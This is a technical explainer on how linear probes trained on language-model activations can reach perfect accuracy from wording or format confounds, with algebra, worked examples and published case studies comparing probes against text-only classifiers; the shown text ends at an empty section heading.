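# When a linear probe's perfect accuracy comes from the wording of the prompts

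## What a linear probe measures and what its accuracy can mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. With language models, researchers usually collect these activations from two sets of prompts, one in which a concept such as deception or a favourable opinion is present and one in which it is absent. If the probe can correctly classify new prompts from their activations alone, researchers commonly conclude that the model represents the concept.

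That conclusion is often premature, because two groups of prompts seldom differ only in the concept. They also differ in vocabulary, style, layout or source, and any of these can be enough for a perfect score. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), for example, a probe separated two kinds of task with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The explanation given in the paper is that the two tasks used different words.

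### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding layer, or layer 0, is a table that turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of further layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens (only earlier ones, in the models discussed here), and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, so the vector for a token at layer 20 equals its embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

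The embedding of the word itself therefore remains one term of the sum in every layer, though later terms may outweigh or cancel it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of it survives by using linear classifiers to identify the token from its activation. Their accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell in the middle, partly recovered further up, and declined again near the top.

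### Training a probe and scoring it

Suppose the concept is favourable opinion, and the material is 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the website Yelp, the collection that Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used for sentiment. The researcher runs each review through the model and keeps one activation vector h from a chosen layer. A linear probe gives each vector a score

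w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

and calls the review positive if the score exceeds a threshold. Here d is the length of the vector, and all that remains is to choose the weights w.

The simplest choice is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive reviews minus the average activation of the negative reviews. Logistic regression instead searches for weights w and an offset b that bring 1/(1 + e^−(w·h+b)) close to 1 for positive reviews and close to 0 for negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each group, whereas logistic regression can give less weight to directions in which both groups vary a lot.

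Neither method contains any information about which difference the researcher had in mind. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that, with paired prompts, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. It therefore keeps every difference between them, including any the researcher did not want.

Researchers judge a probe by its score on held-out prompts, which they did not use to fit it. Bajwa and Poesio set aside 20% of their data for this. Accuracy is the share of held-out prompts that the probe labels correctly, and guessing gives 50% when the groups are the same size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two measures can disagree.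 If three positive reviews score 12, 11 and 9 and three negative ones score 8, 7 and 5, the AUROC is 1 because every positive review scores above every negative one. But with a threshold of 0, the probe labels all six positive, so its accuracy is 50%. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because a threshold that suits one kind of probe or dataset may not suit another.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the practice of fitting a separate probe at every layer. It studied image recognition and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last of sixteen blocks. The depth profile is the corresponding curve for a language model, showing probe accuracy from layer 0 to the last layer.

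### Two ways of reading a prompt

A review of 80 tokens has 80 activations at each layer, and the probe needs one vector. Last-token reading keeps only the activation of the final token. The case for it is that attention has given this token access to everything before it, so that, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) puts the argument, its vector can serve as a summary of the whole. Mean pooling averages the activations of all the tokens. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the vectors and then scores the result or scores every token and averages the scores, which is the form in which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes it:

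score = (1/n) × (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · h_n)

In a prompt of n tokens, each token contributes 1/n of the total, so a signal that only a few tokens carry becomes weaker as the prompt grows longer, but it does not vanish.

Neither reading is best in every case. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 concepts and three models. Last-token reading reached an average AUROC of 0.764 and the best method 0.780, with larger gaps on concepts of medium difficulty. When judging a result, it matters more that the prompt's wording affects the two readings differently. A mean over all tokens includes the vector of every word in the prompt, even at layer 0. The final token's vector contains information about earlier words only after attention has moved it there, so a check at the embedding layer can give quite different results for the two readings.

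### One incidental word

Suppose instead that the researcher collected the positive reviews from the pages of small guest houses and the negative ones from the pages of airport hotels, and that every positive review happens to contain the word "breakfast", while no negative review does. A typical positive review is "Lovely breakfast and kind staff", and a typical negative one is "Cold room and rude staff". A probe can then score the same 100% on held-out reviews in at least two ways. Its weights may pick up something about approval and disapproval, or they may pick up the word "breakfast".

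This is a lexical confound, a difference in wording between the two sets that predicts the label but isn't the concept itself. A format confound is the same problem caused by something else, such as layout, length, answer options or dataset of origin. If the guest-house site prints a title above each review and the hotel site does not, a probe can tell the two sets apart by the title line alone. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a probe that distinguished three supposed types of reasoning in the model Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, but each type came from its own benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance after they subtracted what the source, the number of answer options and the response length could predict.

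Memorising the training set is a different fault from relying on a confound. Suppose we remove the confound from the same 2,000 reviews, label them by coin toss, and train on 1,600 of them. If each activation has 4,096 entries, logistic regression without a penalty can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, because it has more weights than training examples. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would mean nothing. The fault is easy to detect, though, because the probe will score about 50% on the 400 held-out reviews.

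Held-out data do not expose every kind of memorising. In tasks that label single words, the same words appear in both training and testing, so a probe that has memorised that "table" is a noun will label it correctly again. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked more generally whether a high score reflects the representation or a probe that has learned the task itself, and devised control tasks with random labels to measure the difference.

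Memorising and confounds also need different remedies. Constraining the probe more tightly reduces memorising, which depends on the probe's capacity, but it doesn't remove a confound, which is in the dataset. Even a very simple probe will find "breakfast" and will still score well on held-out reviews from the same two websites. Adding more reviews from those websites will only make the result look more reliable.

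For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio placed the same true statement after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. They excluded the instruction's tokens from the probe's input because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would have made the task trivial. But the statements are identical in the two conditions, so any difference between their activations must have come from the instruction through attention. That difference could be an intention to deceive or a trace of the word "deceptive". Excluding the instruction's tokens cannot show which it is, and Bajwa and Poesio rest their conclusions mainly on tests with a different kind of data.

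Agarwal's benchmark gives a hint of how much the choice of negatives may matter. For seven concepts, the negative passages are rewrites of the positive ones, and for the other ten they come from separate sources. All six concepts on which every pooling method exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 are among those ten, and the five that stayed near chance all have rewritten negatives. Confounds would produce this pattern, but so might differences between the concepts, since academic tone runs through a whole passage and hedging depends on a few words. Agarwal also required each concept to span at least three source domains, which should limit the effect of any confounds.

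### Four claims behind a score of 100%

When someone reports that a probe detects favourable opinion with perfect accuracy, the report may stand for any of four claims:

1. Something in the texts distinguishes the two groups.
2. A weighted sum and a threshold separate the activations of the two groups at this layer.
3. The model has computed the concept, so that its activations reflect whether a review is favourable however the reviewer phrases it.
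4. The model uses the concept in producing its output.

Researchers have long taken good probe scores as signs of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms, as Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method's pitfalls. Belinkov also noted that researchers had done little to study the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition.

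Held-out accuracy directly supports only the claims about the texts and about linear separation, and its support for those is limited. If a probe classifies 400 held-out reviews without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to reviews collected in the same way.

Because the prompt fixes a given model's activations, a probe that classifies the activations also classifies the texts. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) state formally that a representation R of a sentence S cannot contain more information about the label T than the sentence does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Here I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another.

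Processing a prompt also almost never loses information about it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models of this type, different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations, and they recovered whole prompts exactly from the activations of a single layer. The activations therefore almost surely retain the word "breakfast", along with everything else in the review. A probe can show that a given distinction is also available in a linear form, which matters because the form of information affects how easily it can be used. In Alain and Bengio's example, a computer file of a photograph holds the same information about a lion as the photograph on a screen, but only the photograph on the screen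 helps a person run away in time.

The "breakfast" probe separates the reviews perfectly using a single token, so the separation does not show that the model computed anything about opinions. Similarly, Alain and Bengio found that in an untrained digit-recognition network, a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. By that definition, evidence that the model has a concept of opinion has to come from prompts in which the wording varies independently of the opinion, and a held-out set with "breakfast" in every positive review contains no such prompts.

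Even when a probe has no confound, its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B and broke the activations into thousands of components. Of the 100 components most closely aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though that is far more than chance would give. Removing components that appeared in both rankings changed 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%. Sadeghi and Becker added a direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept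 best was not the one that pushed the output towards it most effectively.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each bracket was. Deleting the directions the probes had found barely affected performance, but blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner ruined it. However, other interventions in the same study indicated that the deleted information plays some part in directing attention. Barez and colleagues also caution that a deletion without effect does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may hold it in more than one place.

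## How differences in wording produce perfect separation

The word "breakfast" can separate the two sets of hotel reviews before the model has done any computation on them. A few lines of algebra show this for mean pooling at layer 0, and also show that a probe there can only count words.

### A probe on averaged embeddings counts words

At layer 0, the activation of a token is simply its embedding. Write e_v for the embedding of vocabulary item v. Mean pooling over a prompt of n tokens gives h, the average of their n embeddings, and the probe's score is w · h + b, where the offset b does the work of the threshold. This equals the average of the individual tokens' scores, so we can group together all the tokens that are the same item. If f_v is the share of the prompt's tokens that are item v, then

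w · h + b = Σ_v f_v (w · e_v) + b

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The quantity w · e_v is a single number, and it is the same in every prompt. The probe is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight, multiplies it by the word's frequency and adds up the results. Word order has no effect. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same tokens, so they receive the same score whatever w is, although only one of them is favourable. (GPT-2 and some other older models also add a vector for each token's position at layer 0. After averaging, that part depends only on the prompt's length, so it gives the probe a length cue but still no word order.)

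Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved the same identity for fastText, a text classifier that averages word vectors and applies a linear layer. By multiplying the linear layer into each word's vector, they showed that one number per word is enough for two classes.

In the hotel example, suppose that w · e_v is 10 for "breakfast" and 0 for every other word. A review of 80 tokens that contains "breakfast" once then scores 10/80 = 0.125, and a review without the word scores 0. A threshold of 0.05 separates the two sets perfectly as long as no positive review reaches 200 tokens.

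Unlike a probe, fastText learns its word vectors during training, so each word's weight can take any value. A probe uses the model's existing embeddings, and training sets only the d entries of w. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weights of about 128,000 vocabulary items therefore all depend on the same 4,096 numbers. This constraint hardly matters in a small dataset. Two hundred prompts of twelve tokens each contain at most 2,400 distinct tokens, and if their embeddings are linearly independent, a suitable w can give them any set of weights.

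In larger datasets the constraint does limit the probe, but it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* that simple combinations of word vectors preserve essentially all the information in the word counts. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019) summarises the result as showing that a linear classifier trained on the combined vectors does about as well as one trained on the full counts. The proof assumes random word vectors, but a language model's embeddings are not random, because words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. This similarity can even help a probe exploit a confound. A probe that gives "breakfast" a large weight will probably give "brunch" a fairly large one too, even if "brunch" never occurred in training.

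For the difference of means, we can write down the direction itself. Let p_v be the average frequency of item v in the positive prompts and q_v its average frequency in the negative ones. Then

w = Σ_v (p_v − q_v) e_v

so the probe's direction is a sum of word embeddings, each weighted by how much more often the positive prompts use that word. If every word has the same average frequency in both sets, w is zero and the probe has learned nothing. Logistic regression gives the same result when the two sets are the same size, since its best solution is also w = 0 when the two averages coincide. Under these conditions, anything that a mean-pooled probe learns at layer 0 comes from differences in word frequency.

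### Many weak cues add up

Few datasets contain a word as convenient as "breakfast", but a probe doesn't need one. Suppose that 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones contain the word "we". If we count its presence as a vote for "positive" and its absence as a vote for "negative", this cue is right 80% of the time. Now suppose there are eleven such cues, and that within each set of reviews they are independent of one another. A majority vote is wrong only when at least six of the eleven point the wrong way, which has probability

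Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(11−k) ≈ 0.0097 + 0.0017 + 0.0002 + … ≈ 0.012

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k cues out of eleven. Eleven cues that are each wrong 20% of the time give a classifier that is wrong about 1.2% of the time. With 21 such cues, the error falls to about 0.1%. Much weaker cues also work if there are enough of them: 101 cues that are each right only 60% of the time give an error of about 2%.

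A linear probe on averaged embeddings can approximate this vote. It uses word frequencies instead of presence and absence, but the two are nearly proportional when prompts have similar lengths and each cue word appears at most once. The probe can also do better than a simple majority by giving more weight to the more reliable cues.

The 1.2% error assumes that the cues are independent, but a reviewer who mentions the garden is more likely to mention the terrace as well. If all eleven cues always agreed, the error would be 20%, the same as with a single cue. Real wording lies between these two cases, so the 1.2% figure illustrates the effect but does not predict the error for any particular dataset. On the other hand, two collections of text from different sources usually differ in the frequency of far more than eleven words, which makes them easier to separate.

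For the same reason, reading the prompts to look for a giveaway word is a poor check. Deleting "breakfast" from every review leaves all the weaker cues in place. A reader is unlikely to suspect a word that occurs in 600 of 1,000 positive reviews and 400 of 1,000 negative ones, but a hundred such words would be enough for an almost perfect score.

### More dimensions than prompts

A probe can also reach perfect accuracy on the training prompts without any cue. It has d weights and an offset, which give it d + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring a score of +1 for every positive prompt and −1 for every negative one gives one linear equation per prompt. If there are at most d + 1 prompts, and no activation lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that passes through the others, these equations have a solution for any choice of labels.

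In a plane (d = 2), a straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, provided the points are not all on one line. This fails for four points. For example, no straight line separates the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label. With 4,096 dimensions, the largest number of points that can be separated under every labelling is 4,097. A set of 200 prompts is far below this limit, so a linear probe can fit all 2²⁰⁰ labellings of the set, including one chosen by coin toss. Above the limit, some labellings cannot be separated, but a random labelling still has at least an even chance of being separable up to about 8,200 prompts.

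Very uniform prompts may not be in general position. If 200 prompts come from a template and use only 30 distinct tokens, their layer-0 averages lie in at most 29 dimensions, so a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed. For ordinary prompts at later layers, it is safest to assume that an unpenalised probe with more dimensions than prompts will fit its training data perfectly, and to draw no conclusion from the fit.

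A held-out split deals with this problem, since a probe that has memorised random labels does no better than guessing on new prompts. *To See or To Please* (2026) demonstrates this in three models that process both images and text. With random labels on 1,000 inputs, the probes' held-out accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. On the same activations, probes trained to distinguish inputs with their proper image from inputs whose image was replaced with random noise reached 0.99 or more.

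The random-label test only partly answers the objection that a probe might separate any two sets of inputs, although the paper presents it as a reply to that objection. Random labels divide one set of inputs into two halves that do not differ systematically, and the chance-level result shows that the probe cannot separate such halves. A probe might still be able to separate any two sets that do differ in some way, and the result for the noise images suggests that doing so is often easy.

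More training data also helps prevent memorising. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376-dimensional activations, so there were fewer examples than dimensions, and reports that its probes can overfit substantially. In a follow-up experiment, the score on one control task rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples.

Neither remedy addresses a confound, because both halves of the split come from the same collection. A held-out test measures whether a pattern in the training half recurs in the other half, and "breakfast" recurs just as reliably as the concept would. Cross-validation repeats this test with different halves. The test prompts must come from a source where the pattern does not hold to expose the confound. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for malicious requests on the first layer of Gemma-3-4b-it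 scored 94.2% on data like its training data and 24.0% on data from elsewhere.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked for the two faults separately. One check shuffled the training labels to test whether a classifier could succeed without any real link between activations and labels. The other gave the same kind of classifier short character strings from the text instead of activations, to test how well the surface text alone predicts the labels.

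### How words reach the higher layers

Most probes use a middle or late layer, where the activations contain much more than embeddings. But each layer adds its results to the existing vector, so the score of a mean-pooled probe at layer L still contains the word-counting sum:

w · h + b = Σ_v f_v (w · e_v) + (average over the tokens of w · u_t) + b

Here u_t is everything that layers 1 to L have added to the vector of token t. The first term has the same form as at layer 0. The second can carry information about the context, but also about words, because what a layer adds to a token's vector depends partly on which token it is. A probe at layer 20 can therefore still rely on word counts unless the later additions cancel or outweigh them.

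With last-token reading, attention has to bring the words to the final position. An attention head computes a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens up to that position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix M. In the first layer, these vectors are still just (rescaled) embeddings. If a head gave every token the same attention, it would add

M × (1/n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n)

to the final token's vector, where x_t is the rescaled embedding of token t. This is mean pooling followed by a matrix multiplication, so a linear probe on the last token could count words after a single layer. Real heads distribute their attention unevenly, which means that some words count for more than others, but the result in the first layer is still a weighted average of word vectors.

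Nikolaou and colleagues prove in the same way that different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations. If two prompts first differ at some earlier position, the parameters of an attention head can be set so that the last token attends almost entirely to that position and copies the word there. So at least one setting of the model's parameters gives the two prompts different last-token activations. The activations depend on the parameters so smoothly that the settings which give them identical activations must then have probability zero.

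A linear probe may not be able to read every word of a prompt from the activations, even though each word leaves a trace in them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between the last-token activations of two different prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. A difference as small as 0.001 may be of little use to a probe with a penalty on large weights. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt exactly, but their method uses the activations at every position and tries candidate tokens until one matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which builds on the theorem, describes the remaining difficulty as computational, since the activations at all positions together fit only one text. How much of the wording a linear probe can read at each layer has to be tested experimentally.

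### How readable words remain at each layer

The broadest measurements come from Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, who probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. They ran complete sentences through each model and kept the activation of one target word at a time. From this vector, a linear probe had to identify the word's lexeme, which is its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). A second probe had to identify its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The English data contain 54,816 words and 7,848 different lexemes. For six of the models, the share of lexemes that the linear probe identified correctly at different relative depths was:

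| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83.2% | 88.3% | 75.5% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

In BERT, a model from 2018, accuracy falls steadily with depth. The newer models lose much less, and those in the last four rows have regained some accuracy by 75% depth. Even in the final layer, a linear probe on these five newer models picks the right lexeme out of thousands about three times in four. Inflection was easier to predict, with accuracy around 90% or more at every depth in English.

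Li and Subramani are cautious about the lexeme results because selectivity was low. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task in which every word form has a random label. They describe it as close to zero, although their detailed results for English reach about 0.18. Low selectivity is a good reason to doubt that the probe has found anything about the structure of the vocabulary, and it also makes lexical confounds a greater concern. At mid-depth in Llama-3.1-8B, selectivity was 14.6 percentage points, so the probe must have been right about 65% of the time when the labels were arbitrary. It could only do this by telling individual word forms apart and attaching a label to each, which is all a probe needs to exploit a confound.

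They also measured lexeme accuracy from the output of the attention heads alone. In the middle layers, it was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the full vector. This is consistent with a word's identity staying in its own vector as the layers add to it, without attention having to supply it again.

A linear probe can use directions in which the activations vary very little, so wording can still confound it when most of the variance lies along other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, a single direction out of 4,096 accounted for at least 90% of the variance at mid-depth, apparently because a few entries of the activation vector take on enormous values. Linear probes at that depth still identified 86.5% of lexemes and 97.4% of inflections.

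*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found a similar dip and partial recovery with a different design. Its probes had to recover the exact token by mapping each activation back towards the model's embedding table, so they measured fairly directly how much of the original embedding remained readable. The texts were 50-token passages from Wikipedia, and the models included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

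A second experiment in the same study suggests that the middle layers have not replaced wording with meaning. It used groups of three sentences. In one group, the first sentence describes people beside a table of open pizza boxes, the second says the same in different words, and the third copies the first except that the boxes are closed. A layer passes if its activations for the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to those for the third. Failures were most frequent in the same middle layers where individual tokens were hardest to read, and they remained common in the upper layers on sentences like these. Performance on standard classification tasks also dipped in the middle layers. On a second dataset, of short factual statements, last-token activations consistently failed more often than averaged ones, so using only the last token does not avoid the influence of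 wording either.

This test measures distances between whole vectors, whereas a trained probe can use one direction and ignore the rest. It therefore shows that shared words strongly affect the overall arrangement of the activations, but not whether a given probe relies on them. The token and lexeme probes are closer to the case of a confounded dataset, but their task is harder because they have to choose among thousands of words, while the hotel probe only has to distinguish "breakfast" from everything else. Li and Subramani also found that most errors fell on rare words, and a word that appears in every positive prompt is not rare in the training data. Finally, a mean-pooled probe adds up evidence over all the tokens of a prompt. Even at mid-depth, where each word is somewhat harder to identify, eighty imperfect readings can add up to a nearly perfect one in the same way as the eleven weak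 cues.

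## Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text

A probe on a late layer may rely on wording, but its score alone doesn't show how much. A researcher can estimate this by training an ordinary text classifier on the same labels, without access to the model, and comparing the two scores. If the classifier separates the hotel reviews as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no reason to think the model has computed anything about opinions.

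### Running the comparison

Different text classifiers catch different cues, so it is worth training several:

- A word-count classifier is a logistic regression with one weight per word. Researchers usually rescale the counts by TF-IDF, which gives a word more influence the fewer texts it appears in. Adding pairs of adjacent words lets the classifier treat "not good" differently from "good".
- A character classifier does the same with short sequences of characters, so it also picks up word endings, spelling and punctuation.
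- A length-and-layout classifier receives a short list of numbers. *Represented but misread* (2026) used 14, including text length, sentence length and punctuation. Line breaks, headings and the number of answer options belong on the list too if the prompts vary in them.
- A sentence-embedding classifier is a logistic regression on the vector that a separate model, built to represent whole sentences, produces for the text.

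Most text-only classifiers are deliberately simple. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news collection, argues for such models because a researcher can inspect the weight of each word. If such a simple model scores close to 100%, a high score can't be evidence of sophisticated inference. Sentence embeddings, however, capture some meaning as well as wording. If the probe ties with a classifier that uses them, the information isn't unique to the model under study, but it isn't necessarily lexical.

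The text classifiers need the same training and test prompts as the probe, and related prompts should stay on the same side of the split. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which safe and unsafe ones share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Tsatsos held out each type of safe request together with its unsafe counterpart, so that no classifier could learn a phrase from one and be tested on it in the other. The vocabulary and its weights must come from the training prompts alone, as they did in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026). The baseline should also be tuned as much as the probe, since a poorly tuned baseline makes any probe look good.

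The results then belong side by side. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes on Qwen3-1.7B with the strongest of up to four text-only classifiers. The inputs were factual questions, and the probes used activations from before the model had written anything:

| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the commoner label | Best text-only classifier | Probe |
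|---|---|---|---|
| The question concerns events after the training data ended | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| The model will refuse rather than give a wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| The model will answer an obscure question correctly | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

The most accurate of these probes reveals little about the model, because nearly every question about recent events names a year, which a text-only classifier can also detect. Kazei calls that result "not evidence of internals". On obscure questions, the probe beats guessing by almost 14 points but is still less accurate than the text-only classifier. Each probe score is the best of 29 layers, so a lead of a point or two can come from picking the best layer alone. Choosing the layer on separate validation prompts avoids this.

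Next, the researcher lists the words with the largest weights for each class. With the hotel reviews, "breakfast" at the top of the list would reveal the confound. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a word-count detector of harmful answers this way. The detector relied on phrases common in instructions, such as "here are" and "start by", which also occur in some refusals. Deleting the top words and testing again, as in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, shows how much of the score depends on them. A small drop doesn't rule out a confound, because the classifier may still be relying on many weaker cues.

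The last step is to repeat the comparison on prompts whose cues point to the wrong label. The researcher has to choose or write these prompts without looking at the probe's or the text classifier's score. If the researcher instead collected the test prompts that the text classifier got wrong, it would score 0% on them by construction, and almost any other classifier would look better.

### Misleading requests in *Structured but Silent*

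Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, followed most of this procedure. They asked whether a language model's activations show what a request calls for before the model begins to answer. Each request has three labels:

- Source: whether the information is in the request or the model's general knowledge, or has to come from outside.
- Transformation: whether looking something up is enough, or the request needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison.
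- World Effect: whether the request only asks for information, or changes something, for example by making a booking.

The three labels define eight classes. "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" needs no outside source, no processing and no action.

The training set had 1,600 requests, 200 per class. Half came mainly from existing benchmarks. This risks a format confound because several classes had their own benchmark. For instance, all the arithmetic problems from GSM8K belonged to one class. For the other half, a language model wrote requests set in areas such as banking or hotels. Every scenario had one request for each class, which weakened the link between topic and label. The main test set had 920 requests: 320 from new scenarios in familiar areas, 400 from five areas that the scenario half of the training set did not include, and 200 based mostly on other benchmarks.

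For each label, Choo and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activation, using 160 validation requests to choose the layer. The chosen layers in Llama 3.1 8B were 14, 7 and 16. They trained the text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests as the probes. Joint accuracy counts a request as correct only if all three labels are right, so guessing would give 12.5%.

For a second test, they had GPT-5 write requests whose wording suggests the wrong value for one of the labels. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the number is in the request. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the requests without seeing the intended answers, and 220 passed the checks. The researchers fixed this set before testing anything on it. In the table, the last three columns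 cover only the requests that mislead about that label:

| Classifier | Main test, joint | Misleading set, joint | Source | Transformation | World Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.26% | 38.64% | 61.04% | 44.29% | 79.45% |
| Words and characters | 85.98% | 35.91% | 64.94% | 44.29% | 76.71% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% | 55.84% | 55.71% | 75.34% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% | 72.73% | 67.14% | 97.26% |

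Probes on three other models gave similar results, with joint accuracies of 92.50 to 94.78% on the main test and 58.18 to 62.27% on the misleading set.

The second comparison, on the misleading requests, tells us more. On the main test, a classifier using only word counts scores 83.26%, so wording and label mostly agree. A probe that detects what a request requires would therefore label most requests the same way as one that detects the associated words, and the Llama probe's 11-point lead could come from reading the same words somewhat better. On the misleading requests, the two kinds of probe should disagree. A probe limited to the text classifiers' cues should fall to about their level, but the Llama probe labelled 133 of the 220 requests correctly, against 85 for the word-count classifier. This is good evidence that it uses something those classifiers lack.

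These results are also evidence that the probe depends on wording. Its joint accuracy fell by 34 points, and on requests that mislead about Transformation it was right 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. For Source, the probe got six more of the 77 requests right than the best text classifier did.

The probe's high score for World Effect needs some care because the researchers label requests strictly by their explicit verbs. For example, "find a hotel" only asks for information, while "verify availability and book" changes something. A probe that picks out the verb would do well without representing any consequences. The word-count classifier was still right on 79% of these requests, but it would have scored below 50% if the wording had consistently pointed the wrong way. Some cues must therefore still have favoured the correct label, and the probe may have used them as well.

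### Near misses in mathematics

A stricter test uses statements whose truth depends on knowledge that the words don't supply. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether models represent which mathematical objects belong to which structures. For example, the integers under addition form an abelian group, which is a group where the order of combination makes no difference. S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not abelian. Gangloff calls this a near miss because the object belongs to the broader structure but not to the narrower one.

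Gangloff made 2,604 statements, such as "x is a c" and "x is not a c", from 18 objects and six phrasings, each with a negated form. Gangloff trained a linear probe on the last token to classify statements as true or false, using the statements about all structures but one, then tested it on the remaining structure with only near misses and genuine members. The AUROC was about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. The same kind of classifier trained on word counts scored 0.20, or 0.58 when Gangloff held out one object instead of one structure.

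A score of 0.20 means that some cue the classifier learned in training, most likely the word "not", predicted the wrong answer in the test. In the full set, most objects are not members of the structure they are paired with, so a statement denying membership is usually true. The test drops all the non-members except the near misses, so such a denial is probably more often false there.

The probe's accuracy could still have come from the object alone, since an object that belongs to many structures is likely to belong to one more. To check this, Gangloff averaged the activations over statements about the same object in the same phrasing, which removes the structure and keeps the object. A probe trained on these averages scored only 0.41 to 0.43. In direct comparisons between pairs such as the integers and S₃, the original probe was right in 66 or 68 of 72 cases in the smaller model, depending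 on the layer, and in all 72 in the larger one. The gap between the probe and word counts is hard to explain here unless the model supplied some knowledge.

### When the scores are equal, and when the probe's is higher

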